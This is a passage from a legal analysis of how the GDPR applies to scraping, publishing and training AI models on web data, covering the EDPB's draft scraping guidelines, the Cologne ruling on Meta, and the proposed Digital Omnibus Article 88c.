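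The measurements support the second claim more strongly. Pythia-6.9b failed to reproduce 86% of the items in the less favourable of the two tests, and Luo and colleagues found that almost nothing could be recovered without clues. But a small share of a large dataset can still include many people. Subramani and colleagues estimate that The Pile contains 12.6 million email addresses, so a model that retained one in a thousand would have about 12,600 of them, and nobody can warn the people affected in advance.

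Low memorisation also protects people only against leaks from the model. The dataset itself contains every record in full, so someone who downloaded the designer's résumé in 2023 can still read her home address, whether or not any model memorised it.

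## What the GDPR allows today

The GDPR has no article on training datasets, so regulators and courts apply its general rules to them. Suppose a nonprofit association in the EU copies posts from several hundred public forums about cars, cooking, software and illnesses. It publishes the collection as full files for anyone who wants to train a model, but trains no models itself. One of its sources is the patients' forum where the graphic designer wrote about her epilepsy under a nickname.

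The association scrapes the forums and publishes the corpus, which a developer downloads and uses to train a model. Scraping, publishing and training are separate acts of processing. Each needs its own legal ground, so one can be lawful and another unlawful.

### A gap in the regulators' guidance

The obvious guidance to consult is the EDPB's draft Guidelines 03/2026 on scraping for generative AI. The EDPB took comments on them from 8 July to 30 October 2026, and in mid-November its consultation page still listed only version 1.0. The final text may differ, and a court may disagree with it.

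The draft guidelines cover private organisations that scrape data to train generative AI or that train on data someone else has scraped. They do not cover public bodies, so a state university that built the same corpus would need other guidance. The association is private but trains no models. It scrapes only to supply others, which the draft does not cover, though the GDPR still applies to it.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American advocacy group, objected to the gap in its comments of 30 October. Its main concern was commercial data brokers, which sell scraped data for many purposes. EPIC argues that if the guidelines ignore these brokers, much of the advice on what to do before scraping will go unused.

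The gap is just as hard to justify for open datasets. If the association trained even one small model on its corpus, the guidelines would apparently apply to its scraping, although the files and the people in them would be the same. Sidley's *What Do the European Data Protection Board’s Web Scraping Guidelines Mean* (2026) points out that the guidelines do apply to a developer who downloads the corpus. By then, however, the association has already published it. An authority investigating the association would probably start from the EDPB's reasoning about scrapers anyway, since the same articles of the GDPR apply.

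### Who is responsible for what

The association chooses the forums and decides why to copy them, so it is the controller for the scraping and the publication. The developer is the controller for the training. According to the EDPB, a scraper is in principle not responsible for what others do with the data.

This would change if a company hired the association and gave it written instructions on which sources and kinds of data to collect. The company would then be the controller, and the association would probably be only its processor, handling data on its behalf. If the two planned the project and chose the collection criteria together, they would share responsibility for both the scraping and the training.

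An open release involves no such arrangement, since the publisher and the downloader may never hear of each other. The designer would therefore have to approach the association and every developer separately. The association still has to consider misuse by others, because an authority weighing the publication counts that risk against it.

### Purpose limitation when anyone may use the data

In the draft, the EDPB writes only two sentences on purpose limitation and refers readers to its 2024 opinion on AI models. It gives more practical advice under legitimate interest, where it says that a developer that has not decided what a general-purpose model will do should at least state the objective of developing it. This includes whether the objective is commercial or scientific and whether the model is for internal or external use.

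A developer can follow this advice, but doing so is harder for the association. It can state its own aim, such as supporting research on spoken German, but its open licence permits unrelated uses. Stating the purpose as AI training of any kind would be accurate but hardly specific. The association could restrict the licence to research, but then the corpus would no longer be open data. Newman (2026) reported in *AI model developers to see EU privacy watchdogs’ guidelines* that the EDPB planned to publish guidelines by the end of the year on further use of data by AI models.

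Once the association has a purpose, data minimisation limits what it may collect. The EDPB wants scrapers to consider synthetic data and set precise criteria before they begin. It advises them to skip sites used mainly by minors and sites that clearly oppose scraping, for instance through robots.txt. During and after collection, it wants them to filter out data with a recognisable format, such as phone numbers, and to anonymise or pseudonymise the rest where feasible. The association could follow most of this advice, and could record when it copied each post, which the EDPB recommends for accuracy. But the EDPB also advises scraping from official and well-maintained sources, which would rule out most forums.

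Hinfey (2026), in *Why Europe's new AI scraping guidelines miss the mark*, questions whether a file built for robots can express a person's wishes. Hinfey is the chief lawyer of Zyte, a scraping company, and so has an interest in the answer. The criticism is fair but limited, because the EDPB does not rely on the file alone. Users who know that a site blocks robots are less likely to expect scraping, but the absence of a block does not amount to consent.

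### Notice to people nobody can contact

Article 14 applies when a controller gets personal data from somewhere other than the data subject. The controller must tell people who it is, what data it has, where the data came from, why it is processing the data and on what legal ground. It must do so within a month, and no later than the first disclosure if it plans to pass the data on. The association would therefore have to inform the forum users by the day it publishes.

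The controller need not inform people individually if this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The EDPB says controllers should judge this for the dataset as a whole, considering the number of people, the age of the data and the safeguards in place. It gives two examples:

- A developer collects posts by thousands or millions of people, without direct identifiers, that go back 20 years. Contacting everyone would take disproportionate effort.
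- A developer collects two years of discussion by a closed group of 5,000 people, with their full names and email addresses. It should inform each of them.

Most of the association's forums resemble the first example. If one of them is small and recent and displays email addresses, the association should write to its members.

A controller that relies on the exception must still publish the information and protect people in other ways. The EDPB recommends a searchable list of the scraped domains and web addresses, with collection dates. An open publisher can provide this more easily than a company that keeps its sources secret, and a developer that reuses the corpus can link to the list. The designer could then find out that the association had copied her patients' forum, but only if she knew the association existed.

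*Regulating the Irreversible* (Privacy World, 2026), a post on a blog of the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, describes such a notice as "addressed to everyone and, in practice, read by no one". It also reads the exception as essentially limited to archiving, research and statistics. This is too narrow, because the exception covers the developer in the first example, who has no stated research purpose. The EDPB does warn controllers who process data for other purposes not to rely on the exception routinely, so the association is in a stronger position if it really processes the data for research.

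### Legitimate interest for each act

Like most private scrapers, the association has to rely on legitimate interest. For each act of processing, it must show that its interest is legitimate, that the processing is necessary for that interest, and that people's rights do not outweigh it.

An interest is legitimate if it is lawful, clearly stated and real rather than speculative. Most projects can meet this condition. The EDPB accepts developing a conversational assistant as an example, and this would cover much language-model training. The association could justify the scraping and the publication by pointing to researchers who need a shared corpus to repeat each other's experiments. It cannot rely on the unforeseen uses that make open data valuable, because those are speculative.

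Processing is necessary if it serves the legitimate interest and no less intrusive method would work equally well. The association could probably collect enough informal German from motoring and cooking forums without scraping the patients' forum. A developer can argue that training a capable model requires a lot of real text, but it seldom requires the nicknames, so the developer should replace them first.

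Necessity is a bigger obstacle for publication. If the interest is research, access on request would serve most researchers nearly as well and expose the posts to far fewer people. The association could reply that auditors should not depend on a gatekeeper, but that justifies access only for auditors. If it instead defined the interest more broadly, as letting anyone use the data, only open release would achieve that, but the interest would no longer be clearly stated.

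The third part, the balancing test, compares the interest with the effects on people. The effects depend on how sensitive the data is, how many people are in it and what could happen to them. The EDPB worries that mass scraping creates a sense of surveillance and leads people to censor themselves. The balance also depends on what people could reasonably expect. Users can expect developers to collect what they upload if the platform is open to everyone, allows scraping and tells them so, but not if it blocks robots and rules out AI training.

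Two of the EDPB's examples suggest how the balancing test would apply to the association. In one, an organisation collects voice recordings from the web to build a voice generator and cannot rely on legitimate interest, because it takes no extra measures to protect the data or limit malicious reuse. In the other, the developer of a text model generally meets the test. It uses only freely accessible content that people have manifestly made public themselves, and it respects copyright opt-outs. It also limits memorisation, restricts harmful output, helps people exercise their rights and lists its sources.

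Most of these safeguards are available only to whoever trains or operates the model. Once the association has published the files, it cannot filter what people find in them or stop them from searching for a nickname. Training therefore has the best chance of passing the test. Scraping can pass if the association selects forums carefully and keeps little that identifies people. Open publication of full posts will probably fail unless the association removes most of what could identify their writers. The EDPB does not rank the three acts itself, and an authority might judge a small corpus of harmless posts more leniently.

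### Safeguards that can change the balance

If the balance goes against a controller, it can add measures that reduce the effect on people. For scraping, the EDPB suggests, among other things:

- leaving out publications that could put particular people at risk of abuse or physical harm;
- leaving out pages that require a login, and open directories where people would not expect bulk copying;
- limiting the period from which the data comes;
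- publicising the collection widely and keeping a public list of scraped sites up to date;
- keeping an opt-out list that people can join before the collection starts;
- deleting or anonymising unnecessary personal data as soon as possible, and replacing names with placeholders;
- removing duplicates, so that a model is less likely to memorise them.

The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024* (2024) states that measures the GDPR already requires do not count as mitigation in the balancing test for legitimate interests. This rule is hard to apply because the EDPB recommends some measures both as mitigation and for data minimisation, which is already a GDPR duty. A scraper that filters out location data may therefore be mitigating risk or only meeting that duty.

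Failing the test at one stage does not automatically make the next stage unlawful. In May 2024, the Dutch data-protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, called scraping personal data "almost always a violation" of the GDPR, according to Pinsent Masons' *Dutch web-scraping guidance warns businesses of GDPR breach risks*. The authority's *GDPR preconditions for generative AI* (2025) distinguished collecting data from using models. It found it plausible that foundation models, the general models on which developers build applications, contain unlawfully collected special category data, but concluded that using such models is not inherently unlawful. A company could therefore be allowed to use a model even if the association broke the law when it collected the training data.

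### Sensitive data collected by accident

For special category data such as the designer's epilepsy, the association needs one of the exceptions in Article 9 as well as a legitimate interest. The exception for data that people have manifestly made public about themselves may cover her own post, but not a post about someone else's illness. Another exception covers nonprofit bodies, but only those with a political, philosophical, religious or trade union aim, and it does not let them disclose their members' data to outsiders without consent.

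Any large scrape contains sensitive data about people who never published it, so a strict reading of Article 9 would make nearly all large-scale scraping unlawful. The EDPB suggests that *GC and Others*, a 2019 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice, may offer a way to avoid this result. Four people had asked Google to remove links from the results of searches for their names. The Court held that the ban on processing sensitive data applies to search engines too, but only within their "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". A search engine therefore has to check a result when the person concerned asks, but does not have to check every page before indexing it.

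The EDPB thinks this reasoning may cover sensitive data that a scraper picks up by accident, if four conditions hold:

- The processing resembles that of a search engine in relevant ways.
- The scraper does not intend to collect the sensitive data, and only a residue of it gets through.
- It is difficult or impossible to know in advance whether the sources contain such data.
- The scraper does what is within its power to prevent the data from spreading.

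The fourth condition requires controllers to filter before collecting, delete sensitive data as soon as they find it or someone plausibly reports it, test the model's resistance to attacks, and monitor and filter its output.

The association cannot use this route for the patients' forum, because it chose a source that consists of health data. It might use the route for a motoring forum post in which a driver mentions epilepsy. But publishing the corpus would make that post available to anyone, which the fourth condition is meant to prevent, so the association would have to find and remove such posts before release.

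Privacy World objects to the comparison with search engines. A search engine can remove one link for one person and prove it did, while a developer cannot reliably remove one person from a trained model. The objection is convincing for models. A dataset publisher is in between, since it can delete a post on request from its own copy but not from anyone else's. If the association kept the corpus on its own servers and let researchers query it there, the comparison with a search engine would be much closer.

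The word "residue" is also open to dispute. In its 2024 guidelines on legitimate interest, the EDPB considered whether it is objectively possible to infer sensitive information from data, even if nobody intends to. Korff (2024), an emeritus professor of international law, told the EDPB that the guidelines were not clear enough on this, particularly for data scraped to train AI. If the possibility of inference is enough to make data sensitive, much of the association's corpus would be sensitive, because years of someone's posts about recipes and holidays may reveal their religion. The second condition would then be very hard to meet.

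### The right to object

Under Article 21, people can object to processing based on legitimate interest if they have reasons connected with their particular situation. The controller must then stop unless it can show compelling grounds that override the person's interests, or needs the data for legal claims. The designer could object that potential clients might connect the nickname with her. The association would struggle to find a compelling reason to keep one post out of millions, but it would first have to locate the post. If it has replaced nicknames with codes and kept no key, she may have to tell it which post is hers.

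Her objection, like a request for erasure, works best before release. In IAPP's *EU Digital Omnibus amendments to GDPR to facilitate AI training*, the lawyer Lokke Moerel argues that a platform can offer its own users an opt-out because it knows who they are. For data scraped from the whole internet, an opt-out would require a global database where everyone could object in advance, which she considers impossible in practice. Moerel also thinks people deserve protection whether or not they remember to opt out, and gives her 80-year-old grandmother as an example. The association has an easier task because it scraped a known list of forums and could ask each one to announce the collection in advance.

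### Research and free expression

The GDPR relaxes several rules for scientific research. Its recitals, which explain the law's aims, define such research broadly enough to include technological development and privately funded work. A controller may reuse data for research without breaching purpose limitation, and can more easily avoid notifying each person. National law may also limit people's rights to access their data and object to its use, and may permit research on sensitive data.

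In return, Article 89 requires safeguards, especially data minimisation. If researchers can achieve their aim with data that no longer identifies anyone, they must use such data. Article 89 does not replace the legal ground, so the association would still need to pass the legitimate-interest test. If processing also serves a purpose other than research, the exemptions that national law grants under the article cover only the research. An open licence lets a university and an advertising company download the same files, so the exemptions are a poor fit for the release as a whole.

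A project that keeps its data and models within research is in a much better legal position. In *AI hot mess*, a critique of recent German rulings, law professor Pesch (2025) argues that training and testing language models solely for research is straightforwardly lawful under the GDPR. Companies could use such work to measure privacy risks before training models for the market.

Open datasets have fared better under copyright law. A photographer sued LAION for downloading a picture from a stock agency whose terms prohibited automated access. *Robert Kneschke v LAION* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that the Hamburg Regional Court accepted that the copyright exception for scientific research applied, and considered that creating a training dataset could qualify. LAION won on appeal in December 2025. These judgments concern the photographer's copyright, so they do not establish that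 LAION could lawfully process personal data about people in its pictures.

Article 85 requires member states to reconcile data protection with freedom of expression. Where necessary, they must provide exemptions for journalism and for academic, artistic and literary expression. A linguist who quotes forum posts in an article could rely on these exemptions, but they may not cover bulk publication. Two Finnish companies published tax data on about 1.2 million people. In 2008 the EU's Court of Justice accepted that publishing such data could be journalism if the sole aim was to disclose information, opinions or ideas to the public. Finland's authorities still stopped the mass publication, although the tax records were already open to the public there. In 2017 the European Court of Human Rights found that the ban did not violate the companies' freedom of expression. The association's claim would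 be even weaker, because it publishes its corpus for training models rather than to inform readers.

### The Cologne ruling on Meta

One court has examined AI training on public posts in some detail. In April 2025, Meta announced that it would train its models on public posts and comments by adult users of Facebook and Instagram in Europe. A German consumer organisation asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an injunction. The court refused on 23 May, and Meta began training four days later.

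Taylor Wessing's *OLG Köln zu Training von Meta-KI-Modellen mit Nutzerdaten* (2025) explains how the court applied the three-part test. The court accepted developing and marketing an AI assistant as a legitimate interest. On necessity, Meta made a credible case that it had considered alternatives such as synthetic data and that they would not work as well. In balancing the interests, the court gave weight to the fact that Meta had removed direct identifiers such as names and phone numbers, used only public posts and let people object before training began. It also took into account that users could expect Meta to use anything they posted after 26 June 2024, because Meta had announced its plans by then. The court thought it less serious if a model reproduced something anyone could already read.

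Users' posts also mention other people. BDK Advokati's *German court takes pragmatic approach to GDPR* reports that the court considered the interference with these people's rights slight. According to heise's *Cologne ruling*, the court held that the ban on processing sensitive data applies to their data only once they ask for its removal. This position is close to the EDPB's later use of *GC and Others*.

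The law firm Freshfields (2025) found the ruling convincing, while Germany's federal data-protection commissioner called it "unbelievable". Pesch objects that Article 9 does not allow a controller to process sensitive data on the basis of legitimate interest. She adds that the court gave too much weight to Meta's objection form, which many of those affected cannot use because they appear in someone else's post. In her view, the judges also failed to examine what Meta would use the model for, which they needed to know to judge the risk.

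Two people who attended the hearing, one from the consumer organisation's side, told Pesch that the judges had seemed ready to rule against Meta on a separate competition-law claim but decided the other way overnight. At the same hearing, the Hamburg regulator gave up his view that language models contain no personal data and announced urgent proceedings against Meta. He dropped that plan after the judgment, citing the need for a consistent European position.

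The ruling is limited because the court decided in urgent proceedings, with only a brief review of the evidence. heise's *Urgent decision* notes that the judgment is final in those proceedings, but the parties can still bring a main action. A Dutch foundation then asked another German court, in Schleswig-Holstein, to stop the training. Digital Policy Alert's *Germany* records that the court rejected the application on 12 August 2025 for lack of urgency, so it did not settle whether the training was lawful.

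The association could cite the Cologne court's reasoning on necessity and on posts that anyone can already read. But Meta can inform users and take objections through their accounts, and the association has no such channel. Meta also did not publish the posts as a dataset, and offering them as a bulk download weakens any argument based on their already being public. The ruling therefore helps a developer that trains on the corpus more than it helps the association publish it.

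### Unworkable rules or unlawful practice

Privacy World complains more broadly that the EDPB admits problems and then imposes duties that ignore them. Someone who crawls the web without criteria cannot know what personal data the crawler will find, yet the EDPB wants them to choose categories and filters in advance. The EDPB also concedes that developers cannot easily delete data from a trained model, yet it counts output filters as safeguards. According to Privacy World, these filters only hide the data, so the balancing test measures the developer's effort instead of the effect on people.

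Privacy World also objects to the copyright condition in the EDPB's favourable example. Civil courts normally decide whether a scraper has infringed a website's rights, and the EU's AI Office supervises copyright opt-outs for general-purpose models. A data-protection authority may lack the contracts and other evidence needed to decide. The blog concludes that the guidelines in practice require a good record of precautions, and wants the EDPB to say so.

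The complaint about unknown content is strongest for crawlers that follow every link and much weaker for the association, which can look at a forum before copying it. A developer that crawls without criteria has chosen a method that prevents it from knowing what it collects, and the EDPB can reasonably ask it to choose another. The complaint about filters is right for models whose weights anyone can download, but a filter on a developer's own servers reduces the effect on people, even if their data is still in the weights.

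EPIC wants the EDPB to be stricter and declare that scraped data can almost never lawfully train AI. Douwe Korff also criticises current practice in *The (ab)use of personal and supposedly anonymised data to train AI models* (October 2026). Lawgent, the law firm that commissioned the paper, summarises his conclusions in *Douwe Korff om träningsdata till AI och EU-rätten* (2026). He argues that the GDPR, as the Court of Justice interprets it, already strictly limits automated decisions that use AI. He finds no justification for the EU AI Act's exemptions for national security, research and testing before a product reaches the market. He also thinks the Act's provision on training data weakens purpose limitation and the protection of sensitive data where people need them most.

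These conclusions concern automated decisions and the AI Act more than scraping, so they do not decide the association's case. But they count against the claim that regulators should relax duties that developers find hard to meet. Korff thinks lawmakers wrote those limits for a reason, and that the difficulty of complying does not excuse processing people's data anyway. Privacy World does not ask for an exemption either, but it thinks regulators should explain what accountability means when a controller cannot know what data it holds. The European Commission has proposed changing the law by adding Article 88c, on legitimate interest in AI development.

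## Should the law presume that AI training is a legitimate use?

The Commission proposed Article 88c in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws. The article would let developers rely on legitimate interest when they train or operate AI. Most private developers already do, and regulators and at least one court have accepted it, so much of the dispute is about what naming AI in the law would change. The package's amendments to the EU's AI Act took effect in July 2026, but its provisions on personal data are still under negotiation.

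### How the article disappeared and came back

The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, have to agree on a text before the GDPR can change. On 11 February 2026, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, adopted a joint opinion on the proposed change. Agence Europe (2026), a Brussels news service, reported that they favoured the rule on AI training as long as it came with safeguards. *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026), a report by the think tank CERRE, says they considered the article essentially unnecessary. These accounts can both be right, because the EDPB had already accepted in 2024 that developers may rely on legitimate interest for training, so the regulators apparently agreed with the rule but saw little need to repeat it.

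The governments went further and dropped the article from their draft of 15 April. Agence Europe's headline, *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*, overstated the effect, since developers could still have used the ordinary legitimate-interest ground. A later draft mentioned AI training only in a recital, which creates no rule of its own. In September, the *Joint Industry Letter Digital Omnibus* (2026) complained that a recital gives businesses too little certainty and that member states might interpret it in different ways.

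Ireland took over the Council presidency in July and proposed in September to restore the article. The campaigner Max Schrems warned of a data "land grab" in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence data 'land grab' looms amid proposed digital changes* (2026). Member states' ambassadors failed to agree on 7 October but adopted a negotiating mandate on 21 October (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). The mandate, Council document ST 14756/26, includes the article as number 88bis.

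Sources disagree on whether Germany supported the mandate. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. noyb's *AI* (2026), a statement by the privacy group Schrems founded, describes the text as approved with Germany's support. Rudl's account is more specific and probably correct about the vote. But Germany's known complaints concerned cookies, trade secrets and burdens on small companies, so its vote does not suggest that it opposed the AI article.

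Other governments opposed that article. According to *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026), Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia objected that the GDPR should not single out one technology. Spain wanted to keep requiring companies to justify their use of real data. Poland, Czechia, Sweden and Denmark pressed for further changes to the law.

Heads of government asked in March for an agreement by the end of 2026, but negotiations cannot begin until Parliament has its own position, which it plans to settle in February 2027. Parliament's two lead negotiators have more than 1,500 amendments to work through and disagree about the aim of the reform. The social democrat Marina Kaljurand rejects any compromise on data protection, while the conservative Aura Salla wants real deregulation and thinks Europe will never have leading technology companies unless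 it lets them use data.

### What the two versions would allow

CERRE describes the Commission's wording in detail. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, gives the fullest summary of the Council's.

| | Commission, November 2025 | Council, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal ground | Legitimate interest "where appropriate", if the controller needs the data to develop or operate AI. Other laws may still require consent | Legitimate interest for developing and operating AI |
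| Safeguards | Data minimisation, protection against leaks of data a model retains, and "enhanced transparency" | Technical and organisational measures that the GDPR already requires |
| Right to object | Unconditional | The ordinary right under Article 21 |
| Sensitive data | A new exception, Article 9(2)(k). Controllers must try not to collect such data and must remove what they find. If that takes disproportionate effort, they must keep it out of outputs and away from third parties | An exception for incidental leftovers. Controllers must delete what they find or, if that is technically impossible, keep it out of outputs and away from third parties |
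| Definition of personal data | The same data can be personal for one holder and not for another | The existing definition stays, but a new Article 25a covers pseudonymised data |

The Council's version gives the designer a weaker right to object than the Commission's. Under the Commission's Article 88c, she could have told a developer, without giving a reason, to stop using her résumé. The Council's Article 88bis would require her to give reasons, and the developer could sometimes refuse. CERRE had criticised the unconditional right because the GDPR otherwise reserves it for direct marketing. CERRE also expects most people not to use such a right, for the same reason that they click through cookie banners.

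noyb dismisses the Council's safeguards because the articles it refers to would apply anyway. Cornelißen reads the text as extending those articles to AI processing on any legal ground. If so, the Council has added something, since people can normally object only to processing based on legitimate interest or a public task. The addition would be of little use against scrapers, who rely on legitimate interest already.

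Reports also differ on how the Council's text defines personal data. White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, says the Council keeps the existing definition, while Rijo describes the result as a relative definition. The Council did not change the definition's wording, but under Article 25a, pseudonymised data is not personal for a third party who cannot identify the people in it. This is close to what the EU's Court of Justice decided in *EDPS v SRB*. The Commission's change would have gone beyond pseudonymised data, and the European Data Protection Supervisor said it "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data."

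The two sides also disagree about who should interpret these rules. The Commission's proposed Article 41a would have given interpretive authority to a body other than the EDPB, but the regulators asked for its deletion and the governments agreed. The Council wants the EDPB to explain what pseudonymisation and anonymisation require in practice. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), a commentary that supports both Article 88c and the exception for sensitive data, criticises this.

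### New law or a restatement

Supporters of a written rule argue that legal uncertainty itself burdens companies. CERRE compares it to a risk premium that companies add to every decision. A large company with its own lawyers hardly notices, but a small one may abandon the project. Companies have some reason to feel uncertain, since Italy's data-protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million over ChatGPT and a court in Rome overturned the fine in March 2026.

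noyb argues that the article would let the profits of AI companies override a fundamental right. On its reading, any use of personal data "in the context of AI" would become lawful automatically. This would include chats and posts from decades ago by people who have never been customers of an AI company. Schrems calls it "digital expropriation".

The wording of Article 88bis supports a narrower reading than noyb's. It confirms that developing AI can be a lawful interest, which the EDPB and the Cologne court had already accepted, but that is only the first part of the legitimate-interest test. Cornelißen concludes that the balancing test still applies, because it is part of the GDPR provision the new article refers to. A developer who fails that test would still be breaking the law.

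Article 88bis could still influence the balancing test. Courts tend to assume that lawmakers add a provision for a reason. If the article only repeats existing law, a company's lawyers can argue that it must mean something more, most obviously that the balance should usually favor AI development. Lawmakers could prevent this by stating in the article that the balancing test is unchanged.

Meta's training on public posts passed the test in Cologne without a special article, so Article 88bis would not have changed the result. The voice generator in the EDPB's example should fail under the new text, as it does now. The article is more likely to matter in close cases, such as when a court doubts that people could have expected the use. CERRE cites the legal scholar Philipp Hacker, who thinks expectations will often count against AI training because people do not typically expect their online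 data to be used for it.

CERRE argues that the AI Act should help define what people can reasonably expect, which would put a developer that complied with the Act in a stronger position. This would make the test more predictable, but it replaces people's actual expectations with what lawmakers later permitted. The designer, for example, posted her résumé in 2016, eight years before the AI Act entered into force.

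Article 88c also removes little uncertainty. The European Law Institute, a body of legal experts, points out that it doesn't explain how to balance interests across a vast training dataset. The Commission's version adds new uncertainties, such as the meaning of "where appropriate" and of "operating" an AI system, a term that EU digital law does not define. It also lets member states require consent in national law. CERRE says in its summary that the article removes "significant legal uncertainty", but finds in its detailed analysis that it "contributes only marginally to legal certainty". The detailed analysis is more convincing, because most of the uncertainty is in the balancing test.

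The exception for sensitive data would change more. In *Meta v Bundeskartellamt*, the Court of Justice held that a controller that collects sensitive and ordinary data together needs an exception under Article 9 for the whole operation. At present, a developer that collects sensitive data by accident depends on courts accepting the EDPB's tentative comparison with search engines. A written exception would settle the matter in the developer's favour, as long as the developer tried to avoid such data and dealt with any it found. In its September letter, industry welcomed the exception even while complaining that Article 88c was gone.

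Read alone, the exception in the Commission's Article 9(2)(k) seems to permit any use of health or religious data in AI. Only a recital limits it to leftover data that the developer does not need, a problem the regulators also noticed. The Council's version allows only incidental, leftover data and rules out deliberate collection, so a developer could not rely on it to scrape the designer's patients' forum.

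### Small developers or owners of user data

Supporters of the presumption say that strict privacy rules protect large companies from competition. CERRE argues that the cost of complying with the GDPR is largely fixed, so it burdens small companies and independent developers most. It cites a study by Jia and colleagues, which found that venture capital for data-intensive European start-ups fell markedly after the GDPR took effect, especially from foreign investors. CERRE warns against blaming the GDPR alone, since fragmented capital markets and other regulation also deter investors. It also cites Johnson's survey of the research, which found that privacy law can redirect innovation toward privacy products while reducing investment in data-heavy ones.

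CERRE received support or input for the project from Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla, though it says they are not responsible for the contents. A larger problem is that these studies examine the GDPR as a whole and do not show how many AI projects fail for lack of a written rule on training. Article 88bis would also leave most of the fixed costs in place, because a small developer would still have to document the balancing test, filter its data and answer objections. The team behind Apertus, the Swiss model, set out to comply with European law and still published almost everything, although it had public supercomputers, which most small developers lack.

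noyb expects the opposite effect. It argues that the main winners would be companies such as Google, Meta and Microsoft, which have collected user data for decades, and that most European companies have neither the data nor the capital to compete with them. Data that European companies process on foreign platforms might also end up with American or Chinese AI providers.

This argument rests on reasoning about market structure rather than on measurement, and its strength depends on the data. Anyone can scrape a public forum, so permission to train on public pages helps start-ups as well as Google. But only the company that runs a service has its users' private messages and search histories, so permission to train on those does not help a developer without users. However, Meta won in Cologne under the current law, so for public posts a large platform would mainly gain lower legal risk from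 the presumption.

Some people who favour reform share part of noyb's concern. CERRE warns that several measures in the Omnibus could strengthen large incumbents, which can best afford repeated legal assessments and have their own data. Salla, the deregulation advocate in Parliament, would like the EU to include European data in trade talks with the United States, so that American companies at least have to pay for it. Berjon criticises the package more broadly in *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security*. He finds a few provisions that really simplify the law and more that would work against the Commission's own aims.

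The Commission could have tested these predictions before it made the proposal. The Council of the EU's *Guidance for further work* (2026), a June note to ambassadors, records that many delegations complained repeatedly about the lack of an impact assessment, particularly for the changes to the GDPR. Under the mandate, the Commission would report on whether the duties of small and medium-sized companies are proportionate. noyb has the better argument about private user data, since competitors do not have that data to use. For public web data, nobody has shown that the article would bring more small developers into the market or keep them out.

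### A publisher that trains nothing

The Commission's Article 88c would do little for the nonprofit association that copies forum posts and publishes them for others. It covers processing that a controller needs for its own interest in developing or operating AI, and the association does neither. The ordinary legitimate-interest ground also covers the interests of third parties, such as the researchers who download the posts. CERRE criticises Article 88c for leaving third parties out. As the article is worded, the association would still have to rely on the ordinary ground.

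The Council's wording may be looser. If the article covers processing "in the context of AI", the association could argue that collecting a training corpus is the first step in developing a model. This argument is plausible for the scraping but less so for publication under an open licence, which also lets an advertiser or a stalker download the files. Even if the article applied, the association would have to pass the balancing test, and open publication of full posts would probably fail it.

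The exception for sensitive data fits publication even less well. A developer that cannot remove such data can keep it on its own servers and block it from the model's output. Both versions require controllers to keep leftover sensitive data away from third parties, which the association cannot do if it publishes the corpus.

Pseudonymisation would not help much either. If the association replaced nicknames with codes and gave the posts to one university that could not identify the writers, Article 25a would treat the posts as non-personal data for the university. But according to Cornelißen, passing pseudonymised data to someone who can identify the people in it again counts as processing personal data. An open release would reach readers who can identify the writers.

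Germany's proposal might have done more for the association. It would have removed "low-risk" processors, including certain companies, nonprofits and private individuals, from the GDPR's scope. Ströbele Romero reports that observers considered the plan unrealistic and that even some of Germany's allies did not support it. An association that publishes thousands of people's posts, some of them about illnesses, would also have struggled to show that its work was low-risk.

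The reform therefore helps companies that keep their data private more than it helps curators who publish it. A large platform could train on its users' posts without showing the files to anyone. A small laboratory would get clearer permission to train on a published corpus, but the reform would not clarify whether the curator may publish it.
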